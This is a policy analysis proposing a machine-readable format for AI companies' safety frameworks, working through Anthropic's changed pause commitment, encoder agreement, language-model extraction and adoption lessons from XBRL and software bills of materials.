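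A validator for safety frameworks could combine these checks with one on quotations.

| Check | Error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing bracket | Anything wrong but correctly typed |
| Structure | A strength of `probably` | `will` entered for a sentence that has "may" |
| Links | A promise tied to a threshold that has no record | A promise tied to the wrong threshold |
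| Dates | A version replaced before it took effect | A plausible but incorrect date |
| Quotation | A source passage that isn't in the document | An accurate quotation that the encoder misunderstood |

The quotation check is easy to run and would catch passages that a careless person or a language model had reworded or invented. It would sometimes raise false alarms, because text copied from a PDF can have stray hyphens and line breaks.

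A validator examines only the records it receives. If Example Lab's framework contains 60 promises and its file contains the 40 most impressive, the file can pass every check in the table. Software could help by listing each sentence in the framework that contains a word such as "will" or "must" and isn't quoted in any record. A person could then decide which of those sentences are promises.

A set of valid rules can also leave gaps. Suppose a customer asks Mavračić's banking agent to send £500 to a new payee, and the request passes every other check. The rule that allows payments applies only to known payees, the rule that requires a supervisor applies to new payees only from £1,000, and the rule that forbids payments doesn't apply. The paper prints only some of the rules, so another may cover this case, but none of the validator checks it lists tests for such gaps. Example Lab's framework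 could likewise have thresholds for models that help novices and for models that replace experts, but no rule for models in between.

Compulsory fields can make a card less accurate. The Policy Cards validator requires every card to refer to at least one item from each of NIST's risk framework, an ISO standard and the EU's AI Act. An author whose agent has no connection with Europe can satisfy it by adding any of the accepted AI Act references, which makes the card less accurate than if the author had left the field blank.

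Even a faultless record doesn't show that the safeguards work, since, as Piez writes, "documenting security is not the same as having it".

### Vague promises in precise-looking fields

A more serious objection is that even a complete and accurate record can make a vague promise look precise. Suppose Rival Lab promises that its filter will block 99% of a published set of requests for working exploits before anyone outside the testing team uses a model at its cyber threshold. Example Lab promises "appropriate safeguards" by the same point. Both records contain `apply_safeguards`, `before_internal_use` and `will`. A table of these values would show identical entries for the two companies, though an auditor could test only Rival Lab's promise.

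Example Lab would benefit from the resemblance without lying. Readers tend to assume that a completed field contains something definite, and a file with no blanks makes a company look careful. In prose, readers can at least notice a vague word such as "appropriate". Piez warned that a badly designed security format could be worse than none, and the same criticism would apply to a framework format that hid such words.

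A schema can keep the developer's original wording and record its vagueness as a value. In the illustrative schema, `standard` holds the developer's own word and `precision` classifies it. A promise is `measurable` if it gives a number or names a test that an outsider could check, `described` if it gives criteria in words, and `left_open` if it relies on a term such as "appropriate" or "sufficient". Rival Lab's promise would be classified as `measurable` and Example Lab's as `left_open`. A reader could then search for every firm promise on cyberattacks whose standard the developer has left open, which would be slow to do with PDFs.

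Designers should adopt this reply, but it leaves several problems. The first chart made from the data will probably omit the source passages, because they are too long to fit, and it may omit `precision` too. Designers can require software that displays `strength` to display `precision` beside it, but they can't stop a journalist from copying only the `strength` column into a spreadsheet.

Classifying a promise also takes judgement. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk seems `left_open`, but the company could argue that other parts of its framework describe what "sufficiently" means, which would make it `described`. A developer that encodes its own framework has a reason to choose the more flattering value, and the validator will accept either. Designers can test how often independent encoders agree, but even if they do, the categories would still be too coarse to capture some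 differences. Two promises can both be `left_open` even though one company publishes its reasoning each time it decides what is appropriate and the other never does.

A `measurable` promise can also be undemanding. If Rival Lab chose easy requests for its test set, its filter could block 99% of them and still let through most of what a skilled attacker would try. The record would be accurate, and the promise would rank above a vaguer one from a company with much better safeguards. Once readers sort by `precision`, developers will have a reason to promise whatever is easiest to measure.

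## Encoding a framework and testing the result

Anthropic's commitment on pausing development is a harder test of the schema than an invented commitment would be, because the company rewrote it in February 2026 and readers still disagree about what the old version required. Encoding both versions shows which fields changed and reveals two things the schema has no place for.

### The promise before version 3.0

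The key sentence is in section 6.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If a model in training becomes too capable for the security that Anthropic has in place, the company promises that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level. ASL-3 security protects a model's weights against most thieves, but not against state programs that single out Anthropic.)

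The actor (Anthropic), the action (pause training) and the strength (`will`) come straight from that sentence. The other fields take more reading.

1. For the trigger, the encoder needs the rest of section 6.2 and its footnote. The model in training must match or exceed one that already requires ASL-3 security. Anthropic compares the two by "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms.
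2. Section 2 explains which models require ASL-3 security. A model does if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also does if it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.
3. The standard of proof is in section 3.3. If Anthropic can't show that a model falls well short of a threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
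4. The exception is in footnote 17, two pages after the promise and attached to a sentence about who approves changes to the policy. If another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent protections and so poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

The footnote doesn't mention pausing, but a lower standard is easier to meet, so a pause could end early or never begin. An encoder who stopped at section 6.2 would leave the exceptions field empty.

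The encoder also needs a second record for the introduction's broader commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures. The sentence in Section 6.2 covers only ASL-3, and Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections by February 2026, so that sentence required little further action. The broader commitment would also apply to more dangerous models.

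Executives may approve interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, while the company works towards the full standard. Anthropic doesn't explain in the text whether training could resume once these measures were in place, so the encoder should record the gap in a note instead of guessing.

### The promise after version 3.0

The new promise is in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under the heading "Anthropic in the lead". The company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". Here are the two versions side by side.

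| Field | Version 2.2, section 6.2 | Version 3.0, "Anthropic in the lead" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trigger: the model | As capable as one that requires ASL-3 security | "Highly capable": for now, able to fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Trigger: other companies | None | No competitor will soon have such a model |
| Proof | Inability to rule out the capability | A determination about the model, and "clear evidence" about competitors |
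| Action | Pause training | Delay development and deployment |
| Standard | ASL-3 security, judged sufficient for the model | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Deadline | When the model in training reaches that level | "As needed" |
| End | When Anthropic meets the standard | When Anthropic meets the standard, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strength | `will` | `will` |
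| Exceptions | Anthropic may lower the standard if a rival takes serious risks | None stated |

Only the actor and the strength are the same. The action is broader because it now includes deployment. Almost all the other changes make the promise less likely to apply.

The "End" row has no counterpart in the schema, which has a field for when an action must start but not for when it may stop. That didn't matter for a promise to run a test. For a pause, the end is half the promise. The schema's trigger also holds a single threshold, while the new promise has two conditions that must both be true. A revised record could hold them like this:

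```json
"trigger": {
  "all_of": [
    {
      "about": "own_model",
      "threshold": "highly_capable",
      "proof": "developer_determination"
    },
    {
      "about": "competitors",
      "condition": "none will soon have such a model",
      "proof": "clear_evidence"
    }
  ]
},
"ends_when": {
  "any_of": [
    "standard_met",
    "developer no longer believes it has a significant lead"
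  ]
}
```

Appendix A has two more rows. One covers Anthropic's other promise to delay, which applies when all its closest competitors have strong protections that it doesn't yet match. The other covers cases where a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but "will not necessarily delay", so the record for this row needs a different action.

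The change record should therefore link the old promise to two new ones and label the edit `split`. The developer's changelog only describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) presents the update as a way to keep what has worked and improve transparency. The reason for changing the pause is in the policy's introduction, where Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That argument belongs in the change record's field for the stated reason.

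### Whether a reader of the record would understand the change

Someone who looked only at the strength field would think nothing had changed. Someone who counted promises to delay might think Anthropic had strengthened its policy, because the number rose from one to two. Someone who read the trigger would learn that the promise now depends on competitors, but might not see how much that matters.

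Suppose, for example, that a model is far past the thresholds in both versions and Anthropic doesn't yet have adequate security for it, even at ASL-3.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Delay, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every rival at that level has strong protections | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A rival at that level has weak protections | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers the standard | No promise to delay |
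| Nobody knows how close the rivals are | Pause | Anthropic's "best judgment" |

The third row describes a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. The fourth row shows the effect of the `proof` field. Uncertainty about a model's abilities led to more protection under the old version, but uncertainty about competitors may mean that no promise applies under the new one. A program could generate most of this table from the two records, but only because `about` and `proof` have fixed values. If the encoder had put the whole trigger into one free-text field, a person would have to work out the table again.

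Readers of the prose have also disagreed about it, so the record can be imperfect and still be an improvement. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay also concedes that readers easily got the impression of a binding promise, and it holds Anthropic responsible for that. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter insists that the old text clearly presented the commitment as unconditional. Earlier, a contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy "neither strictly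 requires pausing" nor would lead Anthropic to pause in practice.

These people are partly arguing about what would be two different fields in a machine-readable record. Footnote 17 is an exception within the promise, while Anthropic's power to rewrite the policy applies to every promise in the document. A record that listed them separately wouldn't settle whether Anthropic misled anyone, but it would show which one each side was relying on.

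The four situations could also serve as questions in a comprehension test, with some readers given the two records and others the two PDFs.

#### Events that the record leaves out

A record of promises doesn't show whether a trigger has occurred. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic states that the model itself hasn't met the threshold, but calls that assessment uncertain.

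This threshold also defines "highly capable", so the first condition for a delay may now be true. The second condition, about competitors, is separate. A single yes-or-no field for "threshold met" would have forced the encoder to contradict either the filing or the system card. A dated status record that states whether it concerns one model or the company's overall progress could hold both claims.

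A company may also do more than it has promised. Later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. It also announced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. The company's chief executive described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a safety risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's voluntary measures steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, an encoder shouldn't add them to the record of the framework, so readers will need another source to find out what the company is currently doing.

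### Measuring agreement between encoders

Anyone who publishes such records should first check that two people, working separately from the same instructions, fill them in the same way. In an invented example, two encoders each label the same 40 clauses from a framework as either a commitment (`will`) or an intention (`intends_to`).

| | B: commitment | B: intention | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
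| A: commitment | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| A: intention | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total for B | 22 | 18 | 40 |

They agree on 18 + 12 = 30 of the 40 clauses, or 0.75. But two people labelling clauses at random would also agree fairly often. Encoder A chose "commitment" for 24 of the 40 clauses (0.60) and Encoder B for 22 (0.55). If their choices were independent, both would choose "commitment" 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the time and "intention" 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51.

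Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

> kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These encoders scored about halfway between the two, which is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. That isn't good enough for a field that people will use to compare companies, because the two encoders would publish different labels for a quarter of the clauses. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 40 clauses, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.76.

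#### What to revise when agreement is low

The ten disputed clauses are more useful than the kappa. The encoders should go through them together and sort them by cause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains several phrases that would probably divide people:

| Phrase | Reason to call it a commitment | Reason to call it an intention |
|---|---|---|
| "We will strive to avoid" | The verb is "will" | Anthropic promises only to try |
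| "We will work toward a practice of" | The verb is "will" | No date, and no promise to arrive |
| "We expect to continuously meet" | It sounds confident | It is a forecast, and Anthropic adds that it can't guarantee the result |

The instructions for the illustrative schema cover "plan to" and "aim to" but none of these. A new rule might count a promise to try as `intends_to`, whatever verb introduces it, and not count a forecast with no action as a promise. The second part needs a third label, which the encoders didn't have, and a missing label is often the reason for low agreement.

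Training will fix disputes that arise because one person forgot a clear rule. If reasonable people read a sentence in two ways, no rule will settle the dispute, and the record should be marked as ambiguous until the developer explains the sentence.

The encoders should then try the new instructions on 40 fresh clauses, since they would remember the answers to the old ones. Suppose they now agree on 20 commitments and 16 intentions and disagree on the other four, with each encoder labeling two of the four as commitments. Agreement is 0.90, chance agreement is about 0.50, and kappa is 0.80.

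Kappa can hide a consistent bias in the labels. In the first test, the ten disagreements ran in both directions, six one way and four the other. If Encoder A had chosen the stronger label in all ten, kappa would have been slightly higher, at 0.52, even though every disagreement would have favored the developer. Kappa can also be very low when encoders mostly agree, if nearly every clause is a commitment. If two encoders both choose "commitment" for 36 of 40 clauses and disagree on the other four, two in each direction, they agree 90% of the time, but their kappa is just below zero. Designers should publish the full table of counts for each field along with the kappa.

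The calculation also starts from 40 clauses that somebody had already picked out. Two people who start from a PDF may not find the same clauses. Both encoders could also miss a footnote like number 17, which is easy to overlook, and still agree perfectly.

### Whether language models make the format unnecessary

A sceptic could argue that encoding the frameworks is no longer necessary, because a language model can read them whenever someone has a question. This requires no committee to agree on fields and no cooperation from the developers, and the model can answer questions that no designer foresaw.

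The evidence on automatic extraction from AI documentation is mixed. Mamirov and colleagues showed how cheap automatic scoring is, but not how accurate. Simpler software can fail badly. The program used in the study of AI bills of materials found no statements of intended use, though Bhat and colleagues had found them in at least half of the documents they read. A current language model would surely do much better, but how much better it would do on safety frameworks is an open question.

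Accuracy on contracts or privacy policies wouldn't establish accuracy on safety frameworks. Lawyers tend to put familiar clauses under familiar headings, but Anthropic put an exception to its pause commitment in a footnote about something else. Designers would have to make their own test by having two people each encode a framework and resolve their differences, then using the agreed version as the answer key.

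A test of the encoding would need at least two figures, precision and recall. Suppose a framework contains 60 promises, and a model returns 57 records, of which 54 match real promises. Precision is the share of records that are right, which is 54 ÷ 57, or about 95%. Recall is the share of real promises that the model found, which is 54 ÷ 60, or 90%. The six missed promises are a greater worry than the three wrong records, because nothing in the output shows that they are missing.

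Per-field accuracy can also overstate how reliable the records are. If a model fills in each of the seven commitment fields correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 70% of records (0.95⁷) will have all seven right. In practice, errors would cluster in the difficult passages, so more records would be entirely correct. An average across fields would hide the most harmful case, a model that does well on actors and badly on exceptions.

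A better argument for the format than models' mistakes, which will become less of a problem as models improve, is that some answers aren't in the prose. In version 3.0, Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic, readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. These are very different, since doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

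Between February and April, no person or machine could have extracted the right answer with confidence. A good language model would have pointed out the ambiguity rather than picking a meaning and presenting it as fact, as a poor one would have. Only Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity, and a form with a field for "what has to double?" might have prompted the company to do so before publication.

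A developer can dismiss an error in an outsider's record of its framework as a mistaken inference, but it has to correct an error in a record it stands behind, because there it has misdescribed its own policy. The two kinds of record can look identical, so the schema should list who drafted a record separately from who confirmed it. Language models could draft nearly all the records. A record might then go from `drafted_by: software`, to a check by a second person, to `confirmed_by: developer`, and readers could filter records by stage. AGORA already does part of this by marking its summaries as awaiting validation until a second editor has reviewed them.

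Language models do much of the typing and searching, and they make it feasible to encode the frameworks of companies that won't cooperate. But without shared fields and definitions, nobody could compare two outsiders' records of the same framework.

### Four encoding faults and their signs

Some mistakes are common enough to look for by name.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Lost exception | The exceptions field is empty, but the document contains an "unless", a "might" or a footnote on the subject that no record quotes |
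| Stale record | The version number is older than the one on the developer's website, or a linked definition has changed |
| False match | A mapping pairs two terms as equivalent, but their definitions have different numbers, baselines or actors |
| Withheld item recorded as absent | The entry is `not_stated`, but the document mentions a confidential list, a redaction or a private annex |

Even a developer's own summary of its framework can omit an exception. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic describes its old policy as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This omits footnote 17, which allowed for lower safeguards because of what other developers were doing. An encoder who relied on Anthropic's summary, or on most outside summaries, would record the old promise as firmer than it was and so exaggerate the change.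 Encoders can avoid this error by searching the whole document for each term in the promise. In this case, searching for "Required Safeguards" would have led to the footnote, but searching only for "pause" would have missed it.

Records of safety frameworks quickly go out of date. Anthropic published versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so the first four lasted 34 days each on average. An outsider who took five weeks to encode one would usually finish after it had been replaced. AGORA's entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* dates the policy to October 2024 and summarises a system of safety levels that Anthropic no longer uses to define future safeguards. AGORA may describe later versions elsewhere, but a reader of that entry could easily think it described the current policy.

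Checking quotations won't catch every stale record. The row on "Anthropic in the lead" has the same wording in version 3.4 as in version 3.0, so it would still pass a quotation check. But by then Anthropic had twice revised the threshold behind "highly capable". In July it specified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Software should therefore flag a promise for review whenever a record it links to changes.

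The same rewrite replaced version 2.2's two thresholds for AI research, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, with a single threshold for automated research in version 3.0. The new threshold is much closer to AI R&D-5, which also required two years of progress in one. Someone matching labels might instead pair it with AI R&D-4, which came first on the list and triggered ASL-3 security, but that threshold was about replacing an entry-level researcher. Even AI R&D-5 isn't an exact match, because its definition came with a number. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated normal progress at about 35-fold a year, so two years in one would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 is 1,225). Version 3.0 gives no such figure, and the example in version 3.4 uses a ninefold baseline. An encoder who carried the 1,000 forward would have given the new threshold a number that Anthropic had dropped.

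Version 2.2 also has a good example of a withheld item. Its weapons threshold is in general terms, but Anthropic says in a footnote that it keeps a list of specific capabilities of concern, which it treats as sensitive and plans to share with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. No text is blacked out, so an encoder could mistakenly enter `not_stated` for the details. The right entry is `redacted`, with a note recording that the list exists and who may see it. Since July, Anthropic has required itself to disclose, at a high level, when it has removed something from its risk reports, which makes redactions in them easier to identify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among its contents, so an encoder knows where to look.

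A company may also remove a promise because it has kept it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former goals, each with its status, the date of its wording and its target date. One goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported that it had finished on 6 October 2026, and took the goal off the roadmap on 19 October. An encoder who compared the September and November roadmaps would see that the goal was gone and label it `removed`, as if Anthropic had given up on it. The list of changes needs a `completed` value, with a link to the evidence.

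## Getting developers to adopt the format

Only twelve companies publish safety frameworks, and new laws and new competitors might raise that number to a few dozen at most. Model cards, by contrast, spread to more than 1.5 million models as a default on Hugging Face. With so few safety frameworks, one regulator or a handful of firms could decide whether a common format succeeds. But in such a small group, each company can also watch the others before committing, and they may all end up waiting.

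### Why every company might wait

Suppose that keeping a record takes a company 60 hours a year. The record saves 20 hours whatever anyone else does, because the company's compliance staff no longer have to search the PDF for promises that fall due. It saves 10 more hours for each other company that adopts the format, because customers and auditors get used to reading records and send fewer questionnaires. With *n* other adopters, the company's net saving in hours is:

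> 20 + 10n − 60 = 10n − 40

| Other adopters | Hours saved | Hours spent | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | −40 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 11 | 130 | 60 | 70 |

Adopting the format saves a company as much time as it takes once four others have adopted it. The first company to adopt it would lose 40 hours, so none does, although each of the twelve would gain 70 hours if they all did. Once all twelve have adopted it, none leaves, because a company that quit would avoid 60 hours of work but lose 130 hours of savings. Both situations are stable, but most of those in between aren't. In a group of four, each member has only three partners and loses 10 hours, so members would leave, while a group of six would attract a seventh.

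A law binding only five of the twelve companies would be enough to change this. Those five would break even, a sixth would gain 10 hours by joining them, and the rest would gain more. If the legislature later repealed the law, no company would want to leave. Companies could also do this without a law if each promised to publish a record provided at least five others did, since none would lose by signing.

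A tool that halved the work to 30 hours would reduce the number of other adopters needed for a company to benefit from four to one. If the work took less than 20 hours, the first company would benefit even if no others adopted the format. That may be achievable, as the forum post *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards* estimates 4–10 hours for a first structured model card and about one hour for each update. However, these figures are guesses, and a safety framework is harder to encode.

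Outsiders could also encode all twelve frameworks. Customers would then get used to the format before any company acted, and each company would only have to check a draft. But a company might get most of the savings without ever confirming its record.

The example leaves out legal risk, which may be the largest deterrent. Sixty hours of work is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but its lawyers may worry about publishing a numbered list of promises that a state can enforce. If they considered that risk as bad as another 100 hours of work, joining would take the equivalent of 160 hours and save at most 130. Such a company wouldn't join even if all the others had, so a conditional pledge wouldn't help. Real companies also differ in influence, and customers would probably change their habits sooner for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic than for five smaller developers.

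### When silence looks bad

Companies might publish records voluntarily if not publishing damaged their reputations. Suppose five companies have frameworks that deserve scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers can't see these scores, so they assume that any company without a record deserves the average, 50. The companies at 90 and 70 publish records to show that they are better than that. The average of the other three is 30, so the company at 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, which gives the company at 30 a reason to publish, and customers can then identify the last company by elimination. Economists call this process unravelling.

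Unravelling can stop early. If publishing costs a company the equivalent of 15 points, the company at 30 would gain only 10 by publishing, so the two weakest stay silent and customers can't tell them apart. Unravelling also requires customers to notice which companies are silent, believe they have something to disclose, and care. Customers must also be able to trust the records and agree on what makes one framework better than another.

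Safety frameworks meet few of these conditions. The frameworks are already public as prose, so a patient reader can find whatever a missing machine-readable record would have contained, and the company can plausibly blame a lack of time. Customers don't seem to care much. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, although the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the company. Even the best performer in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored only 34%, and it might not want a file that shows which fields are empty.

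Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, whose frameworks have no capability thresholds, would compare poorly with other companies. They could refuse to adopt the format, publish records that say they have no thresholds, or press for a format too loose to show the difference. Business groups have already asked for looser requirements in a related case. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised an early outline of NIST's documentation templates for not over-specifying the format and asked for "less prescriptive language". He also wanted NIST to leave out a model's size, the types of algorithms used and the training settings, and he warned that detailed documentation of training data could breach licences and expose companies to lawsuits. Some of those concerns are reasonable, and the Chamber represents both strong and weak performers. But if the designers of a framework format granted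 every such request, a weak company could adopt it without risking its reputation, and readers would learn nothing from the record.

Comparisons that make a company look bad should be fair. The format's designers could let each company see its record before publication and add a one-sentence explanation of any gap. NVIDIA, for example, could repeat its argument that it wasn't developing frontier models. The designers could also leave out any overall ranking, which would penalise a company for every field that doesn't suit its business.

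### XBRL in American financial reporting

The best evidence on compulsory structured disclosure comes from accounting. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began requiring companies to file their financial statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). XBRL labels each figure with a standard tag, so a program can collect, say, every company's net income. The requirement applied first to about 500 large companies. Machine-readable data now appears in 43 of the SEC's 55 core disclosure forms, according to XBRL International's *SEC shares insights into impact of machine‑readable disclosures*.

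Filing in XBRL cost less than many companies feared, and the cost fell further for small companies. AICPA's *XBRL Cost Study reveals lower than expected filing costs* (2018) gives an average of $5,476 for 2017, down from $10,000 in 2014. The 2017 figure covers 1,032 small companies that paid one of thirteen firms to do the tagging. Companies with complex accounts or last-minute changes paid more. The prices exclude the companies' own staff time, and AICPA, an accountants' association, ran the study with XBRL US, which promotes the format. Large companies spent an average of $21,000 on outside help, according to a 2013 survey cited in CFA Institute's *The Cost of Structured Data* (2017).

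Early XBRL filings contained many mistakes. The finance magazine CFO reported that XBRL US ran an automated check on about 3,400 of them and found 18,695 errors among more than 1.6 million tagged facts. That is just over 1% of the facts but more than five errors per filing, and the program couldn't detect every type of error. A 1% error rate might be acceptable to an analyst who wants one number from each of 100 companies, but not to one who wants to rely on a whole filing.

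Few investors and analysts used the SEC's XBRL data at first. Almost four years after the mandate, Trevor Harris and Suzanne Morsfield of Columbia University found that fewer than 10% of those they surveyed used it, according to CFO. They couldn't find any users who were comfortable with its reliability, Compliance Week reported. They also complained about a complicated and unstable set of tags and a lack of tools that fitted into analysts' existing work, according to Columbia Business School. Their criticism is more persuasive because they had been early supporters of the idea.

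Download records are more encouraging. CFA Institute's *Structured Data Benefits to Small Companies* (2018) describes a study that counted about 12.5 million accesses to the filings of 880 small companies between 2012 and early 2015, 61% of them to the XBRL files. Both findings may be right, since a few data vendors could account for many of the downloads and then sell the numbers to analysts who never open an XBRL file. A format for safety frameworks might also reach most of its readers through other people's websites and comparison tables.

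XBRL has since become useful for language models too. Marcelo Farr and three colleagues had AI extract figures from 5,000 annual reports and found that XBRL reduced its errors (Lugo, 2026, *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*).

| Source given to the AI | Error rate |
|---|---|
| XBRL | 9.19% |
| HTML (web page) | 15.75% |
| Plain text | 18.24% |

XBRL almost eliminated the mistake of reading thousands as millions, because filers must enter the full amount in dollars. In the other versions, the AI had to find the unit in a note elsewhere. The word "deployment" causes a similar problem in safety frameworks, since its definition may be pages away from the promise that uses it. But the study tested numbers, not promises, and nearly one in ten answers was still wrong with XBRL.

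The remaining errors in XBRL filings may not do much harm. In *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, Foshag (2025) studied filings that broke data-quality rules written by an XBRL US committee and found no evidence that they left some investors worse informed than others or made share prices less accurate. This was mainly because the errors had little to do with the information investors value. Designers of a framework format should therefore not judge it by how many errors a validator finds, since a missing exception would mislead readers more than a dozen badly formatted dates.

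Companies may also create a custom tag when no standard one fits, much as the illustrative schema allows `other`. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) reports that custom tags made up 19% to 21% of all tags in 2020, depending on the class of company. The rate held steady in 2022 and then fell for most classes. Custom tags were this common even though accountants had shared rules and vocabulary long before XBRL. AI developers have no such shared vocabulary, so the first records of safety frameworks would probably use `other` more often.

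The SEC's June 2026 report to Congress, as summarised by XBRL US (2026), concludes that the benefits of tagging go to investors and other users, while the costs fall largely on companies and the SEC. Companies also benefit, for example through cheaper capital and lower audit fees, according to XBRL International's *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data* (2026). AI developers would get less from a record of their framework, since few investors currently use frameworks to value a company. That makes purely voluntary adoption less likely than it would have been for XBRL.

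### Software inventories after the 2021 executive order

Federal rules issued in September 2022 let each agency decide whether to ask software vendors for a software bill of materials (SBOM), as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains, although people often describe the SBOM as another mandated format. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) says that a May 2021 executive order made SBOMs compulsory in federal software purchasing. The 2022 rules, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, were weaker and told agencies only to get a statement from each vendor that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development.

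Estimates of SBOM uptake vary widely. In a Linux Foundation survey of 341 organisations, 90% were using SBOMs or planning to. But *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) found only about 78,000 distinct SBOM files in more than 94 million public code repositories, or about one for every 1,200 repositories. Many companies presumably send SBOMs to customers privately, and survey respondents can easily say they plan to use SBOMs without ever doing so.

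GitHub can automatically generate a software bill of materials (SBOM) for any repository with dependency tracking switched on, but the quality of these files is poor. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed seven facts that every SBOM should include, such as each component's name, version and supplier. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, and none met the full minimum because they didn't name the suppliers. The files were still useful for finding known security flaws. In nearly every programming language, they could be matched to more flaws than files from the other tools compared, though the matches were less reliable when a component's exact version was missing.

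Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 repositories. On average, the tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of the packages they detected, depending on the programming language, and gave the right licence for a package less than 20% of the time. A year later the main problems remained, and some tools gave different results from their own earlier versions. Wang and colleagues blame standards that don't clearly define what an SBOM should cover or how to check one. The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) lists immature tools as a major barrier to adoption.

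These results are discouraging for safety frameworks, because deciding whether "we will strive to" is a firm promise takes far more judgment than listing the packages in a program. If they required the format before encoders could agree on how to interpret such phrases, regulators would get a complete set of records that contradicted one another.

The policy lasted little more than three years. In January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) withdrew the vendor statements as "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still ask for an SBOM, and those that want one from a cloud provider should ask for a list of what is actually running, not of what the provider tested. In the invented example, companies would keep using the format after a repeal because they had all already adopted it. SBOMs were still far from universal adoption when the policy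 changed.

### Platforms, conferences, buyers and outside encoders

A mandate isn't the only way to spread a format, but some of the methods that worked for model cards don't suit safety frameworks.

| Route | Who has to act | Weakness for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Platform default | The site that hosts the documents | Companies host their own |
| Conference rule | Conference organisers | Companies don't submit frameworks to conferences |
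| Procurement | Large buyers | Buyers may have other priorities, and policies change |
| Third-party encoding | Any competent group with funding | The developer hasn't agreed to the reading |

Platform defaults quickly produce many records but can't supply information the platform lacks, such as the supplier names missing from GitHub's SBOMs. No single site hosts safety frameworks, so the nearest equivalent would be the forms that New York and Illinois may create for the disclosure statements their laws require. If the states built those forms around the schema, companies would produce much of a record by making the required disclosures.

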